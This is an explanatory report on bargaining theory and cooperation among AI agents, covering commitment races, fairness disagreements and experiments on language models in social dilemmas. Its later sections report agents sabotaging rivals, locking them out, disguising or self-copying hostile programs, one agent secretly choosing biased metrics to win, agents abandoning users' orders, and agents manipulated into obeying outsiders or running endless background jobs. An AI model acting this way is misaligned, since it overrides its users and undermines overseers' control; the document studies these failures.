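But an AI agent could commit to erasing private information after using it, which a person can't do at will. If A's software could bind A to leave B 75 next year, B would have no reason to attack. A rising power can also give away part of its new strength, as European states sometimes did when they gained territory and compensated their rivals.

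### Goods that cannot be split

Some goods cannot be divided, such as a throne or the last ticket to a concert. Fearon accepted that this could in principle cause a war, but he found few convincing cases. The parties can usually pay each other, add a second issue to the deal, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without fighting over them.

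In the standard example, tossing a coin for the whole prize is worth 50 on average to each side, compared with 30 from fighting. But the loser of the toss has nothing and could still expect 30 from a fight, so it has an incentive to reject the result. This fits Powell's (2006) argument that indivisible goods are not a separate cause of war and that such cases are really commitment problems.

AI agents could plausibly make very small payments and run lotteries that neither side can rig. If so, indivisible goods should cause less conflict between them than between states, provided that something makes the loser accept the lottery's result.

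### Threats and extortion

In the examples so far, the dispute exists before the bargaining starts. An extortionist instead creates the dispute by threatening harm and demanding payment not to cause it. Suppose an attacking agent has broken into a firm's computers and demands 30. If the firm refuses, the agent can destroy data worth 50 to the firm, at a cost of 5 to itself. The threat is empty unless the agent can commit in advance to carrying it out, because once the firm has refused, destroying the data would cost the agent 5 and gain it nothing. If the agent has committed itself and the firm knows this, the firm pays 30 to avoid losing 50.

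The firm can defend itself the same way, by binding itself never to pay. If the attacker learns of this in time, it has nothing to gain from the threat. If both bind themselves before either learns of the other's commitment, the attacker destroys the data, the firm loses 50 and the attacker loses 5.

Hammond and colleagues call the power to make believable commitments "dual-use" because it can help extortion as well as cooperation. A ransomware gang, for example, can demand more if its victims are sure that payment will restore their files. AI could strengthen threats by making attacks cheaper and by carrying them out automatically under complicated conditions, so that victims don't have to believe a person would go through with them.

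During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built an automated system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. As in Critch's story of automatic retaliation, a false alarm could be catastrophic. Keeping a person in control reduces that danger but can make the threat less believable, so whoever relies on the threat has a reason to remove human control.

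A human override may also fail. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to stop it and chose to trust the system. This was an accident, not a response to a threat by another agent, but it shows that an override may not help much when operators have so little time to decide. Extortion of one AI agent by another is still a forecast.

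### Races to commit first

Commitments can also lead to conflict in ordinary bargaining over the prize of 100. Suppose A and B would normally split it evenly, but each can first bind itself to demand 70 and to fight if it gets less. If only one commits, the other accepts the remaining 30, since it would also get 30 by fighting. If both commit, their demands total 140 and they have to fight. The table gives A's payoff first.

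| | B stays flexible | B commits to 70 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A stays flexible** | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| **A commits to 70** | 70, 30 | 30, 30 |

Committing gets A 70 instead of 50 if B is flexible, and leaves A no worse off if B has committed. The same is true for B. If both commit, each gets 20 less than under the even split.

With a demand of 65, the game becomes Chicken. Giving way is now worth 35 and a fight is worth 30, so an agent that learns of the other's commitment in time will give way. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns anything about the other.

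*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that advanced AI systems could fall into this trap. The argument is about agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten others whenever it expects them to give in, and will give in to a believable threat unless its reputation would suffer too much. Whoever commits first can therefore control what the other does. "First" here refers to how much each agent has learned when it commits, which may not match the order in time. Agents would do better as a group if they all thought longer before committing, but each does better by committing early, when it understands less.

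In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems commit to punishing bullies but define bullying by different standards of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains from a deal. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

Respected theories of fairness can recommend different splits. Suppose A and B have 100 to divide and get nothing without a deal, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of its maximum, here two thirds, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If A has committed to refuse less than 67 and B to refuse less than 50, no deal is possible, even though each demands only what is fair under one of these theories.

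Kokotajlo argues that high capability may not prevent this, because the pressure is to commit before thinking long enough to see the danger and choose a better commitment. He also responds to the objection that people rarely get into such fights. He says that people do in conditions of anarchy, and that AI systems differ from people in relevant ways. An AI system can make a drastic commitment by changing its own code, and others may find that commitment easier to believe. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against than people.

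The argument is informal. Kokotajlo described his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held" and said he was not certain the problem was big, though he added in 2020 that he thought it was among the most important things to think about. The incentive it identifies is real, as the table shows. How strongly that incentive would affect an AI system depends on whether the system can bind itself irrevocably and whether others can verify this. Agents that could read each other's source code might make conditional commitments that don't conflict. Another proposal is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents interact that leaves no principal worse off, however the agents would have played the original game.

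### Disagreement about what is fair

Agents can fail in the same way without a race. The bargaining range usually contains many deals, and the agents have to select one. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when two agents each select a fair deal but use different standards of fairness.

Their simplest game is a version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to go to the same concert but prefer different ones. If they choose differently, both get 0. When the game is symmetric, with payoffs of 3 and 2 at one concert and 2 and 3 at the other, a coin toss that both can see gives each an average of 2.5, and every impartial standard recommends it. Stastny and colleagues made the game asymmetric:

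| | Both choose Bach | Both choose Stravinsky | Fair coin toss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Player 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Lower of the two | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Product | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |

A utilitarian standard maximises the sum of the payoffs and selects Bach. An egalitarian standard maximises the lower payoff and selects Stravinsky. The Nash solution maximises the product and selects the coin toss. All three are impartial, meaning that swapping the players' names changes nothing. Impartiality still rules out some equilibria. For example, no impartial standard would select payoffs of 1 and 11 over payoffs of 15 and 10.

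Stastny and colleagues used a richer test in which two agents collect coins on a grid. The agents must step on a shared coin together to collect it, and it benefits one agent more than the other. Each private coin belongs to one agent, which can take it alone. Always taking the shared coin gives the highest total reward. A standard that penalises inequality lets the disadvantaged agent take a private coin now and then.

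One training method, a form of tit-for-tat, taught an agent to cooperate by a chosen standard and to punish a partner that departed from it. The other, LOLA, uses no explicit standard. It is a kind of opponent shaping, in which a learner accounts for how its actions change what the other agent learns. After training, the researchers tested agents with their training partners and then with agents from separate training runs.

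In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and an ordinary coin game, agents usually also cooperated with partners they had not trained with. In the two bargaining games, they did slightly worse with new partners trained on the same standard and much worse with those trained on a different one. LOLA agents also failed with new partners in the concert game, because agents from separate training runs had learned to choose different concerts. Incompatible expectations can therefore arise without any developer choosing them.

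The scores below are for the tit-for-tat agents in the bargaining coin game. A score of 1 means the best possible result by at least one of the standards, and 0 means that cooperation failed.

| One agent's standard | Partner: total | Partner: less inequality | Partner: either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

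The score of 0.12 comes from a pair that disagreed about fairness. Stastny and colleagues found that the tit-for-tat agents mistook some of their partner's fair-minded moves for defection and punished them. Another pair, with the standards swapped, also disagreed but scored 0.92. A likely explanation is that each agent's standard favoured that agent in the first pair and its partner in the second.

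The agents marked "either" first check whether a partner is following another acceptable standard. If so, they choose again between the two standards instead of punishing. Replacing one agent in the failing pair with a flexible one raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was replaced.

The disadvantage of being flexible is that an agent ends up following a stubborn partner's standard. In the concert game, suppose player 1 is utilitarian, player 2 is egalitarian, and each follows an equilibrium strategy. Player 1's best reply to player 2's strategy is to go along with it, so player 1 can get at most 2 on average. By the same reasoning, player 2 can get at most 1. Two such players therefore always do worse than they could. If player 1 adapts, it gets 2, but player 2 then gains by refusing to adapt. A principal who expects to meet flexible agents has a reason to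 send a stubborn one, which is the same incentive as in a commitment race.

These experiments are a small-scale demonstration. The agents were small networks that could not communicate but had exact information about each other's rewards, and the researchers supplied the list of standards. The researchers also discarded some training runs, including runs of the concert game in which agents trained on the utilitarian standard learned the egalitarian outcome.

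It is uncertain whether the result carries over to language models. Models that learn from similar human text may share ideas of fairness, and they can discuss which standard to use, as Stastny and colleagues proposed for future agents. But companies that train negotiating agents separately without agreeing on a standard would recreate the conditions of the experiment. Hammond and colleagues warn that an agent trained against too narrow a range of negotiating partners could become badly overconfident about what others will accept.

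## Do language models cooperate in social dilemmas?

Since 2023, researchers have tested many language models on the prisoner's dilemma and similar games. Cooperation rates range from 0 to 100 per cent, and the same model can cooperate almost never in one test and almost always in another. More capable models have done better when cooperation takes planning, as in managing a shared resource. Models that reason before they answer have mostly cooperated less in games where simple arithmetic shows that defecting gives a higher score.

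### Reinforcement learners, 2017 to 2021

Even before language models, greater ability could make agents more or less cooperative. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of reinforcement learners in two small video games. In one of them, Gathering, two players collect apples that grow back after a delay. Each can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a set time. Firing earns no reward, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself. After 40 million steps of training, players fired often when apples grew back slowly or removal lasted a long time, and less when apples were plentiful.

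In the other game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and a catch earns more if both are nearby. The researchers calculated what peaceful and aggressive strategies earned against each other and found that both games could take the form of a prisoner's dilemma. But larger neural networks made players more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to how hard each strategy is to learn, which a payoff table doesn't show. Hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone.

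A learner can also do well with the partners it trained with and badly with others, as in Stastny and colleagues' bargaining games. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced more than 80 scenarios to test for this. The tests exposed weaknesses in standard methods that did not show up during training.

### Sharing a pasture, 2024

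In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave language models a commons to manage. In their simulation, GovSim, five agents running on the same model share a fishery or a pasture, or own factories that pollute. In the pasture, each agent decides every month how many sheep to graze. The pasture holds at most 100 hectares of grass. Each sheep eats one hectare a month, and the remaining grass then doubles, up to that limit.

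Five shepherds with 10 sheep each can graze a 100-hectare pasture forever, because the sheep eat 50 hectares each month and the other 50 grow back to 100. If each shepherd has 12 sheep, the herds eat 60 hectares in the first month, and the remaining 40 grow to 80. The second month leaves 20, which grow to 40, and the sheep eat all of it in the third month. The larger herds eat 160 hectares in total, which the smaller herds surpass in the fourth month.

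Even the best model preserved the resource in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Communication reduced overuse by 21 per cent, and negotiation made up 62 per cent of the agents' dialogue. Piatti and colleagues also tried "universalization", in which an agent considers what would happen if everyone acted as it plans to. It helped groups preserve the resource significantly better.

These figures are now out of date, but *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, a replication, reproduced the original claims about model size. Another follow-up, *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), suggests that agents may fail because they cannot predict the long-term consequences of their actions. If so, many of these groups failed more from poor prediction than from unwillingness to cooperate, and a stronger model should do better.

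Early language models had a different weakness in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which Fontana, Pierri and Aiello studied in *Nicer Than Humans* (2024). According to the summary in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), earlier models were especially forgiving and retaliated less than people do. If Ana's agent forgives everything, Ben's agent can flood the server every day and never face retaliation.

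### Reasoning models, 2025

"Reasoning" models work through a problem at length before they answer. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared four such models with counterparts that answer directly. They ran each model 100 times in each of six games.

In their prisoner's dilemma, two players each have 100 points and can keep them or give them to the other, who receives double. The payoffs are those of Ana and Ben's server game multiplied by 100. In their public goods game, four players each keep 100 points or put them into a pot, which the experimenters double and split equally. A player who contributes loses 50 points overall, but each of the other three gains 50. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated.

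| Models (direct / reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma, direct | Prisoner's dilemma, reasoning | Public goods, direct | Public goods, reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

GPT-4o and o1 may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason step by step. With 15 steps, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96 to 33 per cent. Asking it to reflect on its first answer had a similar effect. Switching on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking, however, hardly changed how much it cooperated. Reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily lead to defection, and the size of the effect seems to depend on how the developer trained the model.

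Li and Shirado then had groups of four play the public goods game for ten rounds, 100 times for each mix of models. Groups of GPT-4o kept cooperating and earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of o1 cooperated about 20 per cent of the time and earned 740. In groups with two of each, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding. GPT-4o started out cooperating 95 per cent of the time and o1 20 per cent, but their rates converged, and the group's overall rate ended below 50 per cent. A principal who chooses an agent by comparing earnings within such a group would pick o1, although everyone earns more in a group without it.

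*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added rewards and punishments. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, a player received 20 tokens, joined a group with or without sanctions, and decided how much to contribute. Each group's contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among its members. If all seven players joined the same group, a player got back about 0.23 tokens for each one it contributed. Members of the group with sanctions could then spend a token to give another member one token or take away three. Each player earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed.

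| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Average payoff per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 |

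The reasoning models, in the last five rows, all contributed less than the four direct models. People contributed 18.3 tokens in the experiment on which the researchers based the game. The researchers ran most models five times, but ran two only once.

The three rows for o3-mini do not fit the paper's title neatly. The model contributed more with more reasoning effort, but its payoff fell. At high effort it earned less than the 40 tokens it would have had if nobody had contributed. Contributions can only raise a group's total, so the loss must have come from punishments. Even so, o3-mini gave more rewards than punishments, like all the other models, while the people in the original experiment punished more often than they rewarded.

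### The Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest that applied Melting Pot's approach to language models. At the NeurIPS 2024 conference, 25 teams submitted agents for five kinds of story: friends choose a pub, fruit merchants haggle, workers consider a strike, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and contestants in a reality show play games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

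The organisers scored the agents on 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen. In some, copies of the submitted agent formed the majority, which tests whether they keep cooperating when a partner tries to exploit them. In others, a single copy joined a group of unfamiliar agents and had to learn their conventions.

The average score was 0.426, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Only five agents did clearly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent". Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

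All teams had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, which sometimes produced meaningless output. Several participants said their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, so the teams may have tuned them too closely to those scenarios. The contest shows that clever code around a weak model was not enough, but it did not test how a strong model would do.

### Newer models, 2026

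*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison, covering 25 models and 38 games, most of them ten rounds long. The models behaved similarly in auctions and coordination games, but their cooperation rates in social dilemmas ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. In experiments, people cooperate in about 37 per cent of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

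A model's average cooperation rate can mislead, because most of the cooperative models adjust to their partner. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after a defection, so its average depends heavily on its partner. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in only 2.1 per cent of rounds even after its partner had cooperated. So the two models do differ, but the exact percentages aren't comparable, because the nine most advanced models faced only fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with one trial per combination, while the other 16 also played one another. The reported total of 51,906 trials also doesn't match the sum of the experiment's two parts, which is about 57,900.

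The models differ more sharply in the last round. The prompts stated the number of rounds, so it was clear that defecting in the last one could not bring retaliation. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round ten, compared with the usual 10 to 20 per cent for people. Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as valuable in itself, but concedes that the model may not reason backwards from the end of the game.

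Memory can also affect cooperation. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how much of the game's history a model could see. With reasoning switched off, five of six models cooperated in at least 93 per cent of prisoner's dilemma rounds at every history length. The sixth, GPT-OSS-20B, cooperated in 87 per cent of rounds with no history, 99 per cent with a history length of 1 and only 25 per cent with a length of 80.

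*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (August 2026) compared eleven models with human data from a repeated public goods game. Eight of the models contributed about as much as people in the first round, but none did by the last. This is because people's contributions decline over time, while seven models contributed more than at the start and three contributed the same amount.

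Contributions fell most among the models that spent the most on punishment (rank correlation −0.84), whereas people use punishment to keep contributions up. The two models that never punished, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, did not change their contributions. With only eleven models, this correlation can't show whether punishment lowered contributions or falling contributions led to punishment, but it is consistent with the poor earnings of o3-mini at high effort.

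### Does cooperation rise with capability?

Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 per cent for GPT-5 Mini, though the larger GPT-5.4 reached 48.4 per cent. Cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 per cent in version 2.0 to 56.8 per cent in version 3. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40 per cent of the time and its larger models about 70 per cent. A model's developer was a better predictor of cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation. Affonso attributes this to training methods, though comparing finished models can't show which part of the training is responsible.

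Results from one-shot games are less mixed. The reasoning models of 2025 usually cooperated less than their direct counterparts, and Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models, whether or not they reason, almost always defect when no added rule makes cooperation individually advantageous. In GovSim, however, larger models preserved the shared resource better. This resembles the earlier contrast between Gathering and Wolfpack. Greater ability helps a model find the move with the highest payoff, which in a one-shot dilemma is to defect. Managing a shared pasture also requires predicting how much grass will be left next month, and greater ability to do that benefits everyone.

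### What such games can show

Some models have given nearly opposite results in different tests:

| Model | High cooperation | Low cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 of 100 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas (Li and Shirado) | 8.3 per cent in repeated dilemmas (Affonso) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 of 20 tokens in a public goods game (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues) | 3 of 100 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas (Li and Shirado) |
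| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma (*The Memory Curse*) | 14.3 per cent after a partner cooperates (Affonso) |

The tests differ in payoffs, partners, length and wording, so these numbers don't show which difference matters most. They do show that none of the percentages is a fixed trait of the model. Comparisons within one test, such as between Claude with its thinking on and off, are more trustworthy.

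Results vary partly because models are given different instructions. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points. Defecting is then the right answer in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and a model that cooperates has misunderstood or ignored the task. They justify this instruction by arguing that points must stand for everything an agent cares about, since otherwise the game would not be a dilemma. That is reasonable for testing how a loyal agent behaves. The near-universal defection they found matches what the argument about loyal agents predicts, but it is not evidence that the models are selfish by default.

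Li and Shirado avoided this problem by giving the models no goal, as did Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. Without a goal, though, a model has to guess what the researchers want, and one that recognises a textbook exercise may give the textbook answer. Such choices may make a large difference. GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of Li and Shirado's 100 prisoner's dilemmas, but only about half the time in most of Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot games, including a prisoner's dilemma with the same relative payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues' goal may not explain the whole drop, because they also had the model reason step by step.

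Repeated games allow for more than one right answer, but they have a similar weakness. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) acknowledged in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* that defection can be optimal even in these games, especially if a player knows the number of rounds and expects the other player always to cooperate.

Models' training data also includes a great deal of writing about these games. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that this is one reason models did best in the prisoner's dilemma. Researchers have tried to keep models from relying on this writing. Affonso replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with random letters, which hides the names but not the familiar payoffs. Li and Shirado did not tell models that the public goods game would repeat, so that the models could not simply apply published advice about repeated games. The Concordia organisers went furthest by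 testing agents in unseen stories, where an agent first had to work out what cooperating would mean.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold their game as a story and changed its parameters to check whether their results held. They tested only two models this way, and Llama 3.3 70B still cooperated while o1-mini still defected. Affonso planned tests with different cover stories, goals and personalities but did not run them at scale.

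Li and Shirado note that language models can suggest cooperative options when a prompt specifies prosocial preferences, and they do not claim that models are incapable of cooperating. Affonso adds that nobody has yet tested whether the measured tendencies carry over to negotiations in ordinary language with real money at stake. Ana's and Ben's agents would encounter their dilemma as a slow server while doing other work, without being told that they were playing a game.

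## What do AI agents do when their tasks conflict?

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports experiments in which agents run into a conflict while doing other work, and nobody tells them that they are in a game. In the main experiment, three copies of one Claude model get instructions that they cannot all carry out. Each copy works on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) and has to rewrite the same program, which runs on a fourth machine, in a different programming language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At the start, none of them knows that the others exist. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

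With every model, the agents soon treated one another's changes as deliberate interference and began to sabotage each other. They cut off rivals' access to the shared machine, ran programs that kept shutting down rivals' work, and disguised their own programs as harmless ones or as a rival's. Some of the hostile programs copied themselves.

Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. In some, one agent won by force, locking the others out. In others, all but one agent gave up, which Anthropic calls passivity. Some ended in a truce, with all three agents agreeing on a way to stop. The rest never settled. With Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved when time ran out. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within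 two hours.

In many of the truces, the agents left each other written apologies, removed their sabotage, explained that their orders conflicted and asked for a human to step in. The 98 per cent figure, however, describes only how the runs ended. In some Mythos 5 runs, one agent locked the others out before restoring their access. A similar lockout at a company would be disruptive even if staff lost access to a server for only an hour.

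### A game of chicken with three players

The situation resembles the game of Chicken, in which each player would rather give way than crash but wants the others to give way. Suppose, for illustration, that a user gets 3 if the server ends up running the language they asked for, 0 if it runs another, and −1 if the agents keep fighting and nothing runs reliably. If all three agents stand down and a human picks a language at random, each user has a one in three chance of getting 3, for an expected payoff of 1. The table shows what one agent's choice is worth to its user.

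| | Both others yield | One other fights on | Both others fight on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **This agent fights on** | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| **This agent yields** | 1 | 0 | −1 |

An agent does better to keep fighting if both others yield, but to yield if exactly one other keeps fighting. The game therefore has three equilibria in which one agent keeps fighting and the other two yield, and each user prefers a different one. Passivity in Anthropic's experiment corresponds to these equilibria.

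The last column, where both other agents fight on, could not arise in a game between two agents. In that case an agent's choice makes no difference, because the server stays unusable either way. A fight among all three is therefore also an equilibrium, since no agent can end it by yielding alone. Even agents that are willing to yield can do badly. If each fights on with probability 1/2, both choices are worth 0 on average, so no agent gains by changing its probability. Half the time, at least two of them fight on.

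An agent that locks the others out doesn't need to wait for them to yield. It gains an advantage by moving first, as in a commitment race, and Anthropic notes that more capable models can take such steps more quickly. The Mythos models often locked out their rivals before resolving the conflict in a better way.

The fights began with a misunderstanding that the payoffs don't explain. At first, an agent saw only that something kept undoing its work, and it took this for hostility. In the episodes that ended well, the agents realised that the others were following their own orders. Unlike a state that bluffs about its strength, these agents had little reason to hide their orders, so a short message could clear up the misunderstanding. Anthropic says the worst escalation, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, happened because they repeatedly failed to consider what the others were trying to do.

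The payoffs also don't explain why a truce would last, because an agent whose rivals have stopped fighting could still raise its user's payoff from 1 to 3 by continuing to fight. A truce would likely last because users want more than what they literally ask for. Someone who asks for a program in Rust presumably also wants colleagues to be able to log in. One Mythos Preview agent considered revoking the others' access and called this "potentially harmful to real colleagues", though it then asked whether an endless fight would be worse.

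### A contest with a favourite

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents decided among themselves to settle the dispute by measuring how well the program ran in each language and keeping the version that did best. The agent working in Rust had proposed this kind of test expecting Rust to win. In its reasoning, it called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught "metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents stopped following their users' orders.

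A server that can run only one version of a program is an indivisible good, so an agent that loses a contest for it has an incentive to reject the result. In Anthropic's set-up, the losing agents accepted the result, although nothing forced them to.

They may have accepted a poor bargain, though. With the payoffs above, a contest that Rust is sure to win is worth 3 to the Rust user and 0 to the others. The other two agents do better by accepting it than by fighting, which is worth −1, but they would do better still by letting an impartial human choose, which is worth 1. The same thing can happen whenever there are several fair standards, as in the bargaining games of Stastny and colleagues. Speed and ease of maintenance are both defensible ways to compare programs, so an agent that proposes the standard can pick the one that suits its user.

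The users had no say in this. Two of them would have found that their agents had bargained away their orders. Anthropic treats the episode as an example of how greater autonomy can reduce human oversight.

### One model, opposite orders, full access

Anthropic wrote the instructions so that no version of the program could satisfy all three orders. The experiment therefore measures what agents do once they are in such a conflict, not how often they get into one. In most companies, someone would notice that three people had ordered incompatible rewrites of the same program.

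The agents also had broad control over the shared machine and could remove other users. An agent with ordinary permissions could not have locked anyone out, and would have had to persuade the others or ask for help. Restricting permissions is an easy safeguard within one company, but it would not cover agents that meet on systems their owners don't control.

All three agents in an episode ran on the same model, and all the models came from one developer. Two copies of Mythos 5 may reach a truce because they reason alike and recognise each other's style of argument. It is unknown whether Mythos 5 would do as well against Sonnet 4.6 or a model from another company. A partner that keeps escalating might exploit an agent that stands down early.

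Anthropic concludes that the ability to cooperate does not follow from general capability, citing the lockouts by its Mythos models. The evidence is mixed, because the older models did much worse on final outcomes. But newer models differ from older ones in training as well as capability, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

### When every agent has the same idea

Copies of a model tend to act alike even when they have a huge range of options. In one of Anthropic's trials, 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. In another, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive. More than half chose either a compiler or a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light). They ran into similar problems that they could have warned each other about.

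Anthropic's agents showed the same tendency in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to each other. They all settled on one strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. In theory, exact copies could treat their similarity as a reason to cooperate. These agents were similar enough to defect together, but apparently did not reason this way.

Another experiment resembles the example of Ana's and Ben's server. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other means of coordinating, the agents flooded the system with programs that tried to get their jobs through 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Anthropic gives figures only for this run, which may be an extreme case. Still, it shows that agents can overload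 a system through their own choices, as in the example, when nobody has presented the situation to them as a prisoner's dilemma.

Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the model is to collaborate. In one successful trial with a forum, 45 agents with identical instructions specialised and built tools as they searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They found 266 flaws, and agents working separately had found only 12 of these. In code that both groups searched, however, the two did about equally well per unit of text processed. The agents using the forum also had a common goal, and a mistake by one did not spoil another's work.

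When agents share a goal but depend on one another's work, some avoid conflict by working separately. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a game together for 12 hours. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by avoiding one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents completed most of their changes while working on shared files. The games were bad in every case.

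### Whom an agent believes

To settle a conflict by talking, agents need to know whom to believe. Anthropic tested this by having an agent make decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four sources. One source lied at a set rate, and the agent could identify it by comparing the overlapping reports. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent.

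Too little trust also causes mistakes. In another test, four agents had to choose between two options, for example in hiring. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, and each agent also had other facts that it needed to share. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. The agents in each group had no conflicting interests, so the failures came from poor use of one another's information.

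In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) found that outsiders can exploit misplaced trust. They gave six agents e-mail, file storage and lasting memory, and connected them to two Discord chat servers. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents fail. The study describes individual cases and does not estimate how often such failures occur.

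In one case, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to co-write a "constitution" for its chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the text. He added special days with their own rules, including one on which Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down. Ash then sent a manipulative e-mail to an agent called Flux. It also shared the link with a third agent, Jarvis, without being prompted, which gave the researcher a possible way to influence Jarvis too.

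In another case, a researcher posed as Ash's owner and made false accusations against a named man, and Ash e-mailed a warning to its whole mailing list. These agents harmed others because they obeyed people who were not their owners, not because their owners wanted different things. Shapira and colleagues found that agents tend to serve whoever speaks most urgently, most recently or most forcefully. The argument that loyal agents can fail together assumes that agents reliably take their principal's side, which these agents did not do.

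Two agents can also waste resources even when they aren't in conflict. A researcher told Ash and Flux to reply to each other's messages with a comment and a further question. They continued for at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) and, without being asked, designed a protocol for coordinating agents. Flux also started a background program to check for new messages indefinitely.

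Contact between agents sometimes made them safer. A researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When the agents later posted summaries of their work, Doug warned Mira that the researcher was using the same approach on both of them, and Mira said it would refuse such requests in future. The two agents had the same owner, though.

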